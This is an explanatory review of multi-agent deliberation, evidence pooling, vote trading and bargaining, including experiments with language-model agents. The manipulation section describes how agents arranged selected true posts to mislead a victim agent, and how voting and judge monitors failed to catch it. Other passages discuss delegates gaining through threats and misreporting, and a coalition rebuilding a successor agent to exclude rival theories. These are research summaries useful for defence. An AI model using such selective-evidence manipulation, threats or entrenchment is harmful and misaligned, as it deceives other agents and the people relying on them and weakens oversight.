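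An agent might fail to mention its private fact, or the others might fail to use it. Li and colleagues distinguished between these failures on 18 tasks by making every agent state everything it knew in the first round. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could reason well from the facts once they had them. Adding a secretary that summarised the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 24.1%, because a summary can't include facts that no one has mentioned.

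Instructions helped somewhat. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% without special instructions, 36.7% when the researchers told agents that they held different information, and 46.7% when they told agents to share all of it. Longer discussions did not reliably help, since accuracy fell to 13.3% when the researchers extended the discussion from 15 rounds to 20. Larger groups also gained less from discussion. The gain was 35 points with three agents and less than 1 point with seven, although the decline was uneven and the researchers had only five tasks for each group size above four.

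A common remedy for early agreement is to make one agent argue against the group, but its effect depended on the model. With one dissenter in a group of four, GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently because the Gemini agents were already sharing their facts and the dissent interfered.

A short procedure worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%. But the tasks suit the procedure. In most of them, each agent holds a single private fact among a handful of common ones, so an agent asked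 for two or more facts over two rounds will probably mention it. An agent that had read a 40-page lease would have to judge which of the hundreds of facts in it the others lacked.

Babu and colleagues' Consilience system chooses each next step during the discussion instead of fixing it in advance. A controller tracks how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree and whether recent messages added anything new. It can then ask the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned, or ask the agent that disagrees most to explain itself. Across 12 models, the system was more accurate on hidden-profile tasks than fixed speaking orders or free discussion. It takes a lot of computation because the controller simulates the possible next messages and the group's reaction to each before choosing one.

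The belief that agents decide better when they exchange reasons is older than language models. In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) ran what they believed was the first simulation to test it for joint decisions about what to do. Two agents had to agree on an action. Each held half of a random set of arguments that an action promoted or harmed some value, such as safety or cost, and each had its own ranking of those values. The agents took turns to put forward an argument, agree to an action or pass. In the comparison condition, called consensus forming, they exchanged nothing and looked for an action that both already found acceptable.

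Across 1.8 million runs, consensus forming failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement. Black and Bentley also scored each outcome by whether the agents would still accept it if they knew every argument. Consensus forming scored higher than dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs, though the two methods usually scored the same when there were only two possible actions. The agents had ideal conditions for sharing, since they never invented an argument, applied their rankings without error, and heard only arguments that were new to them. Consensus forming was also easy to beat, because agents that found no common option failed instead of voting.

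### Counting the same evidence twice

When agents share evidence, each one has to work out whether a report it hears is new. Suppose an agent at even odds on replacing the roof hears about an inspection report that favours replacement 2 to 1. It should move to 67%. If a second colleague mentions the same report and the agent counts it again, its odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A third mention would take it to 89%, even though every mention was accurate and the group still has only one report. Information cascades similarly inflate confidence when agents treat each copied choice as an independent judgement.

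An agent that doesn't know where its colleagues' beliefs come from can at best compromise. The LessWrong review gives the example of a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be that side. The coin is flipped twice, and two agents each see one of the flips, chosen at random. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. Their combined evidence supports a probability of about 99% if they saw different flips, but only 90% if they saw the same one. If they are perfect reasoners and exchange only their probabilities, they reach 94%, because they must allow for both possibilities. If they also told each other which flip they saw, they would know whether the answer is 99% or 90%.

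*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models make this allowance correctly. The model had to judge a hidden yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The dependence between reports from the same source varied from 0 (fully independent) to 1 (exact copies). The prompt included all of this information, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact right answer.

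When three reports from one source agree, they should count as three independent reports at one extreme and as a single report at the other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but a few cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight throughout:

| Dependence between one source's reports | Correct weight of three agreeing reports | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
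|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

In the bottom row, an agent that starts at even odds should end at 65% after seeing three copies of one report. A weight of 2.9 takes it to 86%, about the same as three independent reports would. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and stayed too close to the starting probability, with weights of only 0.7 and 0.8 for agreeing reports in the two middle conditions. Reasoning may explain part of the difference between models, since Opus and Sol reasoned before they answered, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off.

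Shao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell agents to use only the first report from each source so that each source counts once. For Haiku, this instruction removed nearly all of the error when the reports were copies, but made the answers worse when they were independent. Three independent reports at 65% each justify a probability of 86%, and an agent that ignores two of them stays at 65%. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, so answers that had been right became wrong.

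A gentler prompt did almost no harm. It explained that a copy adds nothing and that the value of further reports from one source depends on how they arose. Both prompts assume that the agent knows which reports share a source. Agents in a discussion often don't know this unless the speaker says where a fact came from.

### True facts and a false impression

Reports that are all true and new can also mislead if someone has chosen which ones to pass on. Suppose there are ten facts about the move to a new warehouse, and each favours moving with a probability of 60% if moving is better and 40% if it isn't. A colleague reports three facts, all in favour of moving. If it picked them at random, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, so an agent that started at even odds should now be 77% confident that moving is better. But suppose the colleague looked through all ten and would have reported three favourable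 facts whenever it found them. It would find three 99% of the time if moving is better and 83% of the time if it isn't, so the agent should be only 54% confident.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether selected true evidence could manipulate an agent's beliefs, using 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. Three agents running on GPT-4.1-mini built a feed of posts for each rumour. One chose true items and combined them into a story, one split the story into posts and arranged them, and one checked the posts against the source records. No post could state the rumour as fact. Another agent, the victim, read the feed and wrote down its own interpretation. The researchers showed it the rumour only afterwards and asked whether the feed supported it.

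In one case, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. The victim agents concluded that he was the first person killed, although no post gave the order of the deaths. Across 14 models, agents running on proprietary models accepted an average of 74.4% of the rumours, and those running on open models accepted 70.3%. Success also depended on how the posts were arranged. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single agent that built the feed from one prompt.

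Neither of two common safeguards reliably prevented these conclusions. When five agents read a feed separately and voted, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. When a judge running on another language model read the feed together with the five agents' reports, it accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five agents read the same selection of posts, so their agreement adds little evidence, just as five mentions of one report would. The judge, too, saw only the posts that the manipulators had chosen.

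These numbers have several limitations. The dataset marks the rumours as false or unverified, so some may be true, and the agents' error was to treat them as supported. The judge used a 14-billion-parameter model, and most of the 14 victim models were small or are now old. Some models may already have known about the events. Even so, the method needed no false statements and no knowledge of the victim, and a sender that tailored its evidence to a particular receiver could be more effective.

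Hu and colleagues also tested a warning about weakly supported claims. A separate model labels each post by whether it would establish the claim, if accurate, or only make it plausible. The agent receives the warning when posts in a feed strongly promote a claim but none would establish it. Four models' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points with the warning and "uncertain" as an added answer option, though the added option probably accounts for some of the gain.

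The check has a serious drawback for groups that need to pool evidence, because it looks at one post at a time. In the evacuation task, no single fact rules out the bridge, and the right answer depends on combining facts about the river and the dam. A monitor that flags every conclusion that no single post supports would flag the right answer too. The check detected direct support in only 38.8% of the feeds about claims that were not rumours. To accept the conclusion the village leaders should reach and reject the one the Merabet feed suggests, a monitor would have to check whether the combined facts establish the conclusion.

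### One misinformed agent in an honest group

An agent can share false evidence in good faith, for example after reading an inaccurate web page. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a group of three a false passage about the question and let the group debate. They tested three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on questions of common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. When an agent worked alone, a relevant false passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant text usually lowered it by 6 points or less.

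When three agents debated and one was misinformed, the group did much better than a misinformed agent alone. But debate was never significantly better than a plain vote among three agents that answered separately, one of which had read the same misleading passage. On the moral questions, debate was worse than the vote for all three models, by 7 to 12 points. The group did better than the lone agent because two agents could outvote the misinformed one, and discussion gave that agent a chance to persuade a peer first.

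The misinformed agent did not win peers over by being unusually convincing. Becker and colleagues looked at every case in which an agent that had not read the passage disagreed with another agent, and measured how often it had switched to the other's answer one turn later. After the first turn, agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer less often than that of a dissenting peer that had not read the passage. After the second turn, there was no difference. Part of the early gap arises because a dissenting peer without the passage was usually right, so the gap doesn't show that agents can recognise misinformation.

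The misinformed agent stood out for how often it disagreed. It differed from a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 7% to 39% for the other agents. Each disagreement gave it another chance to change a peer's answer. Suppose it disagrees with each of two peers 70% of the time, another agent does so 20% of the time, and a listener adopts the other agent's answer in a quarter of all disagreements. The misinformed agent then causes 0.35 changes of answer per debate and the other agent 0.10, although they are equally persuasive. The measured figures were 0.17 to 0.53 changes towards the misinformed agent's answer and 0.03 to 0.15 towards another dissenter's.

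Peers also adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). This makes it riskier for a group to adopt the last speaker's answer than to vote. With one misinformed agent, voting beat the last-speaker rule by 6 to 13 points on the moral questions. On the common-sense questions, it did better for only one model.

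When two or all three agents had read the false passage, the comparison reversed, and debate beat the plain vote by up to 24 points, mainly for GLM and GPT-OSS. Debate lets members of a wrong majority, which would automatically win a plain vote, reconsider their answers. But the agents in the plain vote answered only once, so some of this gain may come from reconsidering rather than from anything a peer contributed. A reflection control, in which agents reconsider alone, would separate the two effects.

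True evidence spread better than false evidence in some of these groups. On common-sense questions, a group with a correct passage given to only one of its three agents gained 48% to 81% as much as when all three had one. A false passage given to one agent caused only 25% to 28% of the loss seen when all three had one. The advantage of true evidence was smaller on factual questions, and for GLM it disappeared.

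Becker and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by adding one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised the accuracy of their vote by up to 18 points, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped by 6 to 10 points in the cases where the other two did not already outvote that agent. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers by then.

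## Trading votes

Agents can also change one another's votes without changing any beliefs, by trading votes across issues, a practice known in politics as logrolling.

Suppose three agents vote on two bills, X and Y. The first agent gains 5 if X passes and loses 1 if Y passes. The second loses 1 if X passes and gains 5 if Y passes. The third loses 1 from each bill that passes. No one gains or loses anything from a bill that fails. In a plain vote, both bills fail by two to one. If the first two agents agree to vote for each other's bills as well as their own, both bills pass. Each trader gains 4, the third agent loses 2, and the group gains 6 in total. A plain vote doesn't account for how much each agent cares, and here the trade corrects for that.

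Now suppose each sponsor gains only 2 from its own bill and the third agent loses 4 from each. The traders still gain 1 each from the same trade, but the third agent loses 8, so the total is −6. In both cases the trade harms the third agent, and the traders have no reason to take that harm into account.

### When every trade pays and everyone loses

If several pairs of agents trade votes in turn, each agent benefits from its own trades and suffers from the others'. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that this can leave every agent worse off than if nobody had traded. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) reproduces their example, which has three agents and six bills.

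| Bill | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agents that trade on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 and 3 |
| Y | 3 | −4 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| W | 2 | −4 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Z | −4 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| T | −4 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| V | 2 | 3 | −4 | 1 and 3 |

In a plain vote, every bill passes by two to one and each agent ends with 2. But each agent can do better by trading:

- Agent 2 gives agent 3 its vote on X and gets agent 3's vote on Y. Both bills now fail. Agents 2 and 3 rise to 4, and agent 1 falls to −4.
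- Agents 1 and 2 make a similar trade on W and Z. Agent 1 rises to −2 and agent 2 to 6, while agent 3 falls to −2.
- Agents 1 and 3 trade on T and V. Both rise to 0, and agent 2 falls to 0.

Each trade raises the payoffs of the two agents who make it by 2 each and lowers the third agent's payoff by 6. After three trades, all six bills have failed and every agent has a payoff of 0, instead of the 2 it would have had without any trades. No agent could have protected itself by refusing to trade, because the other two could still have traded at its expense.

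An agent that controls the agenda can cause the same kind of loss without any explicit trade. In another example from Casella and Macé's survey, each of three proposals is worth 3 to one voter and −2 to each of the other two. All three fail if voted on separately. But the agenda setter can split each proposal in half and form three bills, each combining halves of two different proposals. Two voters gain 0.5 from each bill, so all three pass. All three proposals then take effect in full, and every voter ends with −1.

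### Where trading stops

A trade changes which votes are decisive, which can create reasons for new trades. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, ask whether this process ends. They treat votes as physical ballots that change hands, so nobody can break a promise. They also assume that agents are short-sighted, judging each trade as if the vote followed immediately. Trading stops when no group of agents can exchange votes in a way that benefits all of them.

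Trading always stops if agents trade only in pairs and exchange only votes that change an outcome. The proof gives each agent a score, calculated by multiplying the number of votes it holds on each bill by how much it cares about that bill, then adding the results. In Riker and Brams's example, each trader gives up a vote on a bill it values at 2 and receives a vote on one it values at 4, so its score rises by 2. Trades that start from a larger majority can lower a score, but these can happen only a limited number of times. The trades that raise scores must also run out, because a score can't rise above what the agent would have if it held every vote.

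Larger groups can trade in circles. Once all six bills have failed, the three agents can jointly undo their trades and gain 2 each. But that returns them to the start, where two of them can profit by trading again. Casella and Palfrey prove that some sequence of trades always leads out of such a circle to a stopping point. If every profitable trade has some chance of happening at each step, the agents eventually reach a stopping point with probability 1.

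If any group may trade, the outcome at a stopping point is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. Otherwise all the agents together could agree to a better one. But a Pareto optimal outcome can still have a lower total than a plain vote. In the six-bill example, agents 2 and 3 can reach a stopping point by trading first on X and Y and then on W and V. Only Z and T pass, which leaves agents 2 and 3 with 5 each and agent 1 with −8. The total is 2, compared with 6 in a plain vote. The harmful trade on two bills also leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, because undoing it would leave each sponsor worse off by 1.

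A trade can be harmful even if a majority prefers its outcome. Casella and Palfrey show that when there are only two bills, trading always leads to the same outcome, and that if this outcome differs from that of a plain vote, a majority prefers it. In the harmful trade, the two sponsors are that majority.

Vote trading cannot help a group find the Condorcet winner, the combination of results that a majority prefers to every other combination, although its early supporters hoped it would. If a Condorcet winner exists, the plain vote already produces it, because any other combination decides at least one bill against the majority's wishes, and a majority would prefer to reverse that result. Trading always preserves the Condorcet winner when there are only two bills or three voters, but it can lose it in larger cases.

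Agents that anticipated the later trades in Riker and Brams's example could refuse the first one. But when Casella and Palfrey added foresight to their model, the results got worse. Sometimes no sequence of trades leads to a stable outcome, and agents that do trade never end at the Condorcet winner. These conclusions depend on how Casella and Palfrey define foresight, and other definitions might give better results.

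People in a laboratory experiment only partly followed the theory. In *Trading Votes for Votes. A Decentralized Matching Algorithm* (Casella and Palfrey, 2015), committees of five traded votes on two or three proposals. In each of three set-ups, at least two thirds of the committees' final vote allocations were stable. But the results stayed closer to those of voting without trading than the theory predicts, because many trades changed no outcome. Participants instead collected extra votes on the proposals they cared about most, perhaps as insurance against later trades. When those votes went to the side that was already winning, a single vote could no longer reverse the result, which blocked further trades.

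### Trading with an unknown partner

In these models, agents know one another's preferences. Jones instead assumes that two members of a group of 11 consider trading votes on two issues, knowing how preferences are distributed in the group but not each other's views. A trade may change nothing, because the partner already agrees or because the vote is not close. If preferences are symmetric around zero, it is an equilibrium for each agent to offer its vote on the issue it cares less about in return for a vote on the other.

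Jones calculated how many of the trades that agents would offer have a positive expected value for the whole group.

| How agents' preferences are distributed | Trades that help the group |
|---|---|
| Evenly from strongly against to strongly in favour | 11% |
| Mostly close to indifferent | 24.5% |
| Mostly strong, on both sides | 0% |
| As in a US election survey, on economic inequality and regulation | 38.5% |
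| Half strongly against, half barely in favour | about 95% |

The first figure shows why most trades are harmful. On Jones's scale, the strength of a preference runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent cares a about the issue on which it gains a vote and b about the one on which it gives up a vote. A traded vote matters only when it overturns a majority of one:

- On the issue where the agent gains a vote, it gains a. Its partner loses 1/3 on average, because the partner gave up the issue it cared less about. The other nine agents lose 1/2 on balance, because five of them are on the losing side and four on the winning side, with an average strength of 1/2.
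- On the issue where the agent gives up its vote, it loses b, its partner gains 2/3 on average, and the other nine again lose 1/2 on balance.

The two situations are equally likely, so the group gains only if a − b is greater than 2/3. The trader gains whenever a is greater than b. Only one in nine of the trades that benefit the trader also benefits the group.

In the last row of the table, trading helps because the strong preferences are all on one side, so a traded vote tends to move the result towards the agents that care. Jones designed this case to favour trading, and the benefit shrinks when all the agents may trade, because each trade is then less likely to decide the result. The trades that help the group most are also the most valuable to the traders. A rule that allowed trades only when an agent cared far more about one issue than the other would therefore block many harmful trades,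 if agents reported their preferences honestly.

### Selling votes for money

If agents can pay for votes, they don't need a second issue to trade on. But a vote's value depends on who holds the others, so there may be no price at which supply equals demand. In an example from Casella and Macé, two voters prefer option A, which is worth 12 to one and 10 to the other, and a third prefers option B, which is worth 30. The third voter needs to buy only one vote. At a price below 10, neither of the others wants to sell. Between 10 and 12, the voter who values A at 10 wants to sell, but that sale would decide the result and make the remaining vote worthless, so its owner would want to sell too. Above 12, both want to sell from the start.

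Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, avoided this problem by requiring supply and demand to balance only on average. They studied a single decision on which a majority of three opposes a minority of two. Everyone knows which side each voter is on, but not how strongly they feel. Either each side has a leader who trades on its behalf, or voters trade individually in an open market.

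When each side has a leader, the minority wins less often than would be best for the group. Its leader has to buy control from the majority's leader, and offers only half of what winning is worth to the minority in order to keep some of the gain. The sale therefore goes through only if the decision is worth more than twice as much to the minority as to the majority. In the version tested in the laboratory, where both sides' values came from the same range, the minority's predicted win rate is 25%, but the group would do best if it were 50%.

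In the open market, the minority wins 52.5% of the time, although 22.5% would be best. The voter with the strongest preference on each side tries to buy a controlling share, and the others usually sell. The result therefore depends on which of these two voters gets control rather than on the total value to each side. According to Casella and Macé, the minority's share of victories in such markets approaches one half as the electorate grows, however small the minority is.

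With five voters whose values are drawn separately, a plain vote achieves 95% of the highest possible welfare. Trading through leaders raises this to 96.5%, while the open market lowers it to 84.2%. In every laboratory session, Casella and colleagues found that, as predicted, payoffs were higher than under a plain vote when voters traded through leaders and lower when they traded in the open market.

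Quadratic voting is a way of selling votes that does take account of everyone's preferences. Agents buy votes from the organiser instead of from one another, and the price is the square of the number bought, so 1 vote costs 1, 2 cost 4 and 3 cost 9. Each vote costs more than the last, and agents stop buying when the next one costs more than it is worth to them. If all agents think a vote is equally likely to be decisive, each buys votes in proportion to how much it cares about the outcome. In the harmful case from the start of this section, the sponsor of the bill would buy 2 votes for every 5 its opponents bought, and the bill would fail. In the beneficial case, the sponsor would buy 5 votes for every 2 its opponents bought, and the bill would pass.

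Casella and Macé report that quadratic voting raised welfare in the laboratory, and that 90% of experienced groups preferred it to majority rule. They also warn that it rewards collusion. Four votes cost 16 units if one agent buys them all, but a total of 4 units if four agents buy one each. A program that could take part as four separate agents would have the same advantage.

### Binding payments before the vote

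A trader may also break its promise. If the bill it wants comes up first, it can collect its partner's vote and then vote as it likes on the second bill. In experiments that Casella and Macé describe, people who voted on a series of proposals supported one another's early proposals more often than later ones. Agents that expect to meet again have a reason to keep their promises, but a committee that meets only once needs a way to enforce them.

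In *Negotiable Votes*, Grandi, Grossi and Turrini (2019) study what agents can achieve if a central authority enforces payments between them. Before the vote, each agent announces how much it will pay every other agent for each possible set of ballots. The agents then vote, and the authority makes the payments. Each agent has a goal, such as the approval of a particular issue, and cares about money only when comparing outcomes that both satisfy its goal or both fail to.

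In their example, three agents vote on three issues. Each agent wants a different issue approved and doesn't mind what happens to the other two. If each approves only its own issue, every issue fails two to one and no agent reaches its goal. If they all approved everything, every agent would reach its goal, but nothing in a plain vote leads them to do so.

Payments can secure the better result by penalizing agents that break an agreement on how to vote. Each agent promises to pay every other agent a fixed sum if it departs from the ballot it agreed to cast. The sum is more than twice the largest difference in payoff that the vote could make to any agent, so no agent gains by breaking the agreement. If every agent keeps to it, no money changes hands. Grandi and colleagues prove that under majority rule, and under any other rule that agents can't manipulate, such promises can sustain every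 equilibrium in which all agents reach their goals and vote consistently with them.

They also prove that certain bad outcomes can't last. If a group of agents has enough votes to decide the issues it cares about, and its members' goals are compatible, any lasting outcome must satisfy every member, because a dissatisfied member can offer the others enough to switch. But when two such groups want incompatible things, no outcome can last. In one of their examples, one of five agents wants p approved and r rejected, another wants the reverse, and the other three are indifferent. The three can form a winning group with either, so the losing agent can always outbid the winner.

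The theorem on good outcomes covers only cases in which everyone's goals are compatible, so it does not solve the problem of the outsider. When goals are incompatible, the second theorem protects only groups with enough votes to win, which leaves an agent like the third one in the two-bill example unprotected.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009 that a single agent could also use bargaining between delegates to decide what to do when it is unsure which moral theory is right. The agent imagines a "moral parliament" in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being correct. The delegates bargain for one another's support and vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides.

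If delegates expected the option with the most votes to win, a group with 60% of the votes would have no reason to bargain, because it could win every time. In Bostrom and Ord's solution, the option with the most votes does always win, but the delegates believe that the parliament chooses by lottery, so that an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance. Suppose the majority theory's delegates value their preferred result at 10 on one issue and 1 on another, and the minority theory's delegates value theirs at 1 and 10. If the majority gives up the second issue to win the first for certain, its expected value rises from 6.6 to 10. The minority's rises from 4.4 to 10, so both agree to the trade.

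The false belief that a lottery decides the vote can backfire when there are more than two options. Suppose two theories, each with 33% of the delegates, favour different but nearly identical options, while a third theory, with 34%, favours an option that the other two consider terrible. Delegates that believe in the lottery have no reason to unite behind one of the similar options, because a vote adds the same chance to whichever option receives it. The third theory's option then wins with 34% of the vote.

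Delegates also can't trade votes when there is only one decision. If 51% of them represent a theory that slightly favors an option, they outvote the other 49%, even if that option is a moral disaster according to the minority's theory. Decisions made one at a time can also be inconsistent. If three equally likely theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the parliament chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. One proposed remedy is for delegates to bargain over general policies before they know which decisions will come up, so that they can give up influence in cases that matter little to their theory in return for influence in those that matter most.

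### The Nash bargaining solution

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the speeches and votes with a formula, the Nash bargaining solution. Let u_i be the value of an option according to theory i, d_i the value of the fallback that applies if the delegates fail to agree, and p_i the theory's probability. Among the options that every theory rates at least as highly as the fallback, the agent chooses the one with the largest product:

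(u_1 − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2 − d_2)^p_2 × …

An option that leaves one theory no better off than the fallback scores zero, so the formula favours compromises. John Nash introduced the equal-weight version in 1950. He proved that it is the only rule that leaves no mutual gain unused, treats identical parties alike, gives the same result whatever scale each party uses to measure value, and still selects the same option when a rejected one is removed.

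Suppose two theories with probabilities of 60% and 40% must divide a budget of 100 between two causes. Each theory values only money for its own cause, and if they fail to agree, neither cause gets anything. The formula gives 60 to the first cause and 40 to the second.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the first cause would get 40 without an agreement and the second nothing, the theories bargain only over the remaining 60. The first cause then gets 40 plus 60% of the remaining 60, or 76. The fallback could be to do nothing, to follow the most probable theory, or to pick a theory at random, weighted by probability. Each fallback gives some theories a stronger position, and the formula doesn't determine which fallback is right.

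If delegates can affect the fallback, they can gain by making threats. Suppose the second theory's delegates threaten to do something that is as bad as losing 50 by the first theory's standards, and they would lose nothing by doing it. The first theory's fallback drops to −50 and its share of the budget falls from 60 to 40, even though nobody carries out the threat. Because the delegates are imaginary, the agent can forbid threats, but it then needs a rule for telling a threat from an honest refusal to cooperate.

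Delegates cannot change the formula's choice by multiplying all their theory's values by 1,000, because every product grows by the same factor. Under the main alternative, which adds up each option's values weighted by the theories' probabilities, this exaggeration could let a theory with a probability of 1% dominate the decision. But delegates can still gain under the formula by misreporting how good the fallback is. If the second theory's delegates falsely say that the fallback is worth 30 to them, their share of the budget rises from 40 to 58. They could also pretend to care about an issue so that they can demand something for conceding it.

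Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining is somewhat less vulnerable than the weighted sum to improbable theories on which the stakes are enormous. But they tentatively prefer the weighted sum overall, even though it requires a common scale for comparing values across theories and the Nash formula does not.

### Trading preferences instead of votes

Another suggestion is that delegates trade changes in their preferences as well as votes. Two delegates each agree to give some weight to the other's concerns in all later decisions. They then don't need a separate deal for each pair of issues, and neither has to vote against its new preferences.

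In the beneficial two-bill case, suppose each sponsor adds 30% of the other's gains and losses to its own. The second agent's value for bill X changes from −1 to −1 + 0.3 × 5 = 0.5, so it now votes for X. In the harmful case, its value becomes −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, and the bill still fails. If the sponsors instead give each other a weight of 60%, the value becomes 0.2 and the harmful bills pass, so a deal between two agents can still hurt a third. If all three agents gave one another a weight of 60%, even bill X's sponsor would vote against it, because its value for the bill would be 2 − 0.6 × (1 + 4) = −1.

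A majority of delegates could also use its votes to change the parliament itself, which is riskier than trading a vote because the change lasts. If an artificial agent run by a parliament were designing its successor, the delegates of a few theories that together held a majority could vote to build one that represented only those theories. Each theory in the coalition would gain influence, and the theories left out could not stop it.

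*Automated Parliaments*, a proposal from 2023, applies the idea to language models. Each delegate is a language-model agent that represents a moral theory or some other point the designers are uncertain about. The delegates propose answers to a question, discuss and amend them, and vote. People can read the transcript to see where the delegates disagreed. The prototype tested only how delegates score proposed answers, not how they bargain, so it can't show whether they would find good trades or resort to threats and exaggeration. Experiments in which language-model agents bargain can examine this directly.

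## Bargaining experiments with language-model agents

Language-model agents can miss a deal that would benefit all of them, even when they can see every payoff. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had three copies of one model bargain on behalf of three groups, each told to maximise its own group's payoff. One copy, the proposer, picked a single final offer from a list of plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff, which plays the same role as the fallback in the Nash bargaining solution.

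GPT-4.1 agents played 12 games in which three groups had conflicting interests. Each game offered eight plans, and exactly one was better for every group than the fallback, which applied if no offer passed. Ali ran each game under majority rule and under unanimity, in two versions that differed in which earlier messages the agents saw. This gave 24 final votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback, like the outsiders who lose from a vote trade. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both helped all three groups. The other 22 votes ended in the fallback, so unanimity protected the potential losers mainly by preventing deals.

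### A compromise that never reached the vote

Ali then ran smaller games on another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, always under unanimity. Before the proposer chose, the representative whose group would lose under the proposer's favourite plan publicly requested a plan. These are the payoffs in one game:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
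| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requester voted against the offer, and all three groups received the fallback. The proposer's group ended with 41 points when it could have had 57 from the other compromise. If that compromise was sure to pass, offering the 77-point plan made sense only if the requester had at least a 44% chance of voting for it, since 0.44 × 77 + 0.56 × 41 is about 57. In the main experiment, the representative facing a loss voted no on all 83 such offers.

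The rejected plan also had the highest total of the four, at 181 points compared with 169 for the requested plan. A group that wants to maximise its total payoff would choose the plan that the requester vetoed. Under a unanimity rule, the group gives up some of that payoff to protect each member, but the requested plan would have lowered the total by only 12 points, while the failed vote lowered it by 56.

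In all 60 games of the main experiment, the requester asked for a plan that would help everyone. Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The group reached a deal that helped everyone in 31 of the 60 games when the proposer had these counts, and in 6 when it didn't.

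The proposer could have worked out the counts from the payoffs it already had. But seeing them may not have led it to reason about the voters, because it could pick any plan marked "3". A proposer that used the counts to predict the vote and then served its own group would always choose the compromise that gave its group the higher payoff. The proposer chose that compromise 14 times and the requester's plan 17 times.

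Even with the counts, the proposer did no better than chance at choosing a plan that helped everyone. Two of the four plans did, so a random choice would have put one of them to a vote in 30 of the 60 games on average. Without the counts, the proposer did far worse than chance because it usually offered the plan that gave its own group the most. If it had always put the requester's plan to a vote, it would have offered a plan that helped everyone in all 60 games.

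In the money-request games among fifteen agents, the agent that held the money had most of the influence. In Ali's games, the proposer did, because the voters could compare their own payoffs with the fallback and reliably voted for gains and against losses. But Ali's experiment tested one model in all three roles, with known payoffs and a single final offer. A proposer that could make another offer after a veto might learn from the veto.

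### Conceding on the issues that matter least

With several issues to settle, agents can exchange concessions. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate over five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, and it passes if at least four of the five accept. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, each agent receives its own fallback. In one game about permits for local freight depots, the agent for a delivery company had these private scores and a fallback of 62:

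| Issue | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community access | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Workforce transition | 26 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Deployment footprint | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Environmental and noise controls | 3 | 0 | 44 | 27 |
| Operating economics | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The company gets 70 points if it wins its first choices on noise controls and workforce transition. With its worst option on each of the other three issues, it would still end with 71, which is 9 more than its fallback, so it can concede those issues completely to agents that care about them. It can't concede noise controls completely, because an option worth 0 there would limit its total to 56, below its fallback. But it could accept its second choice on noise controls, worth 27, and still reach 83 if it got its first choices on everything else.

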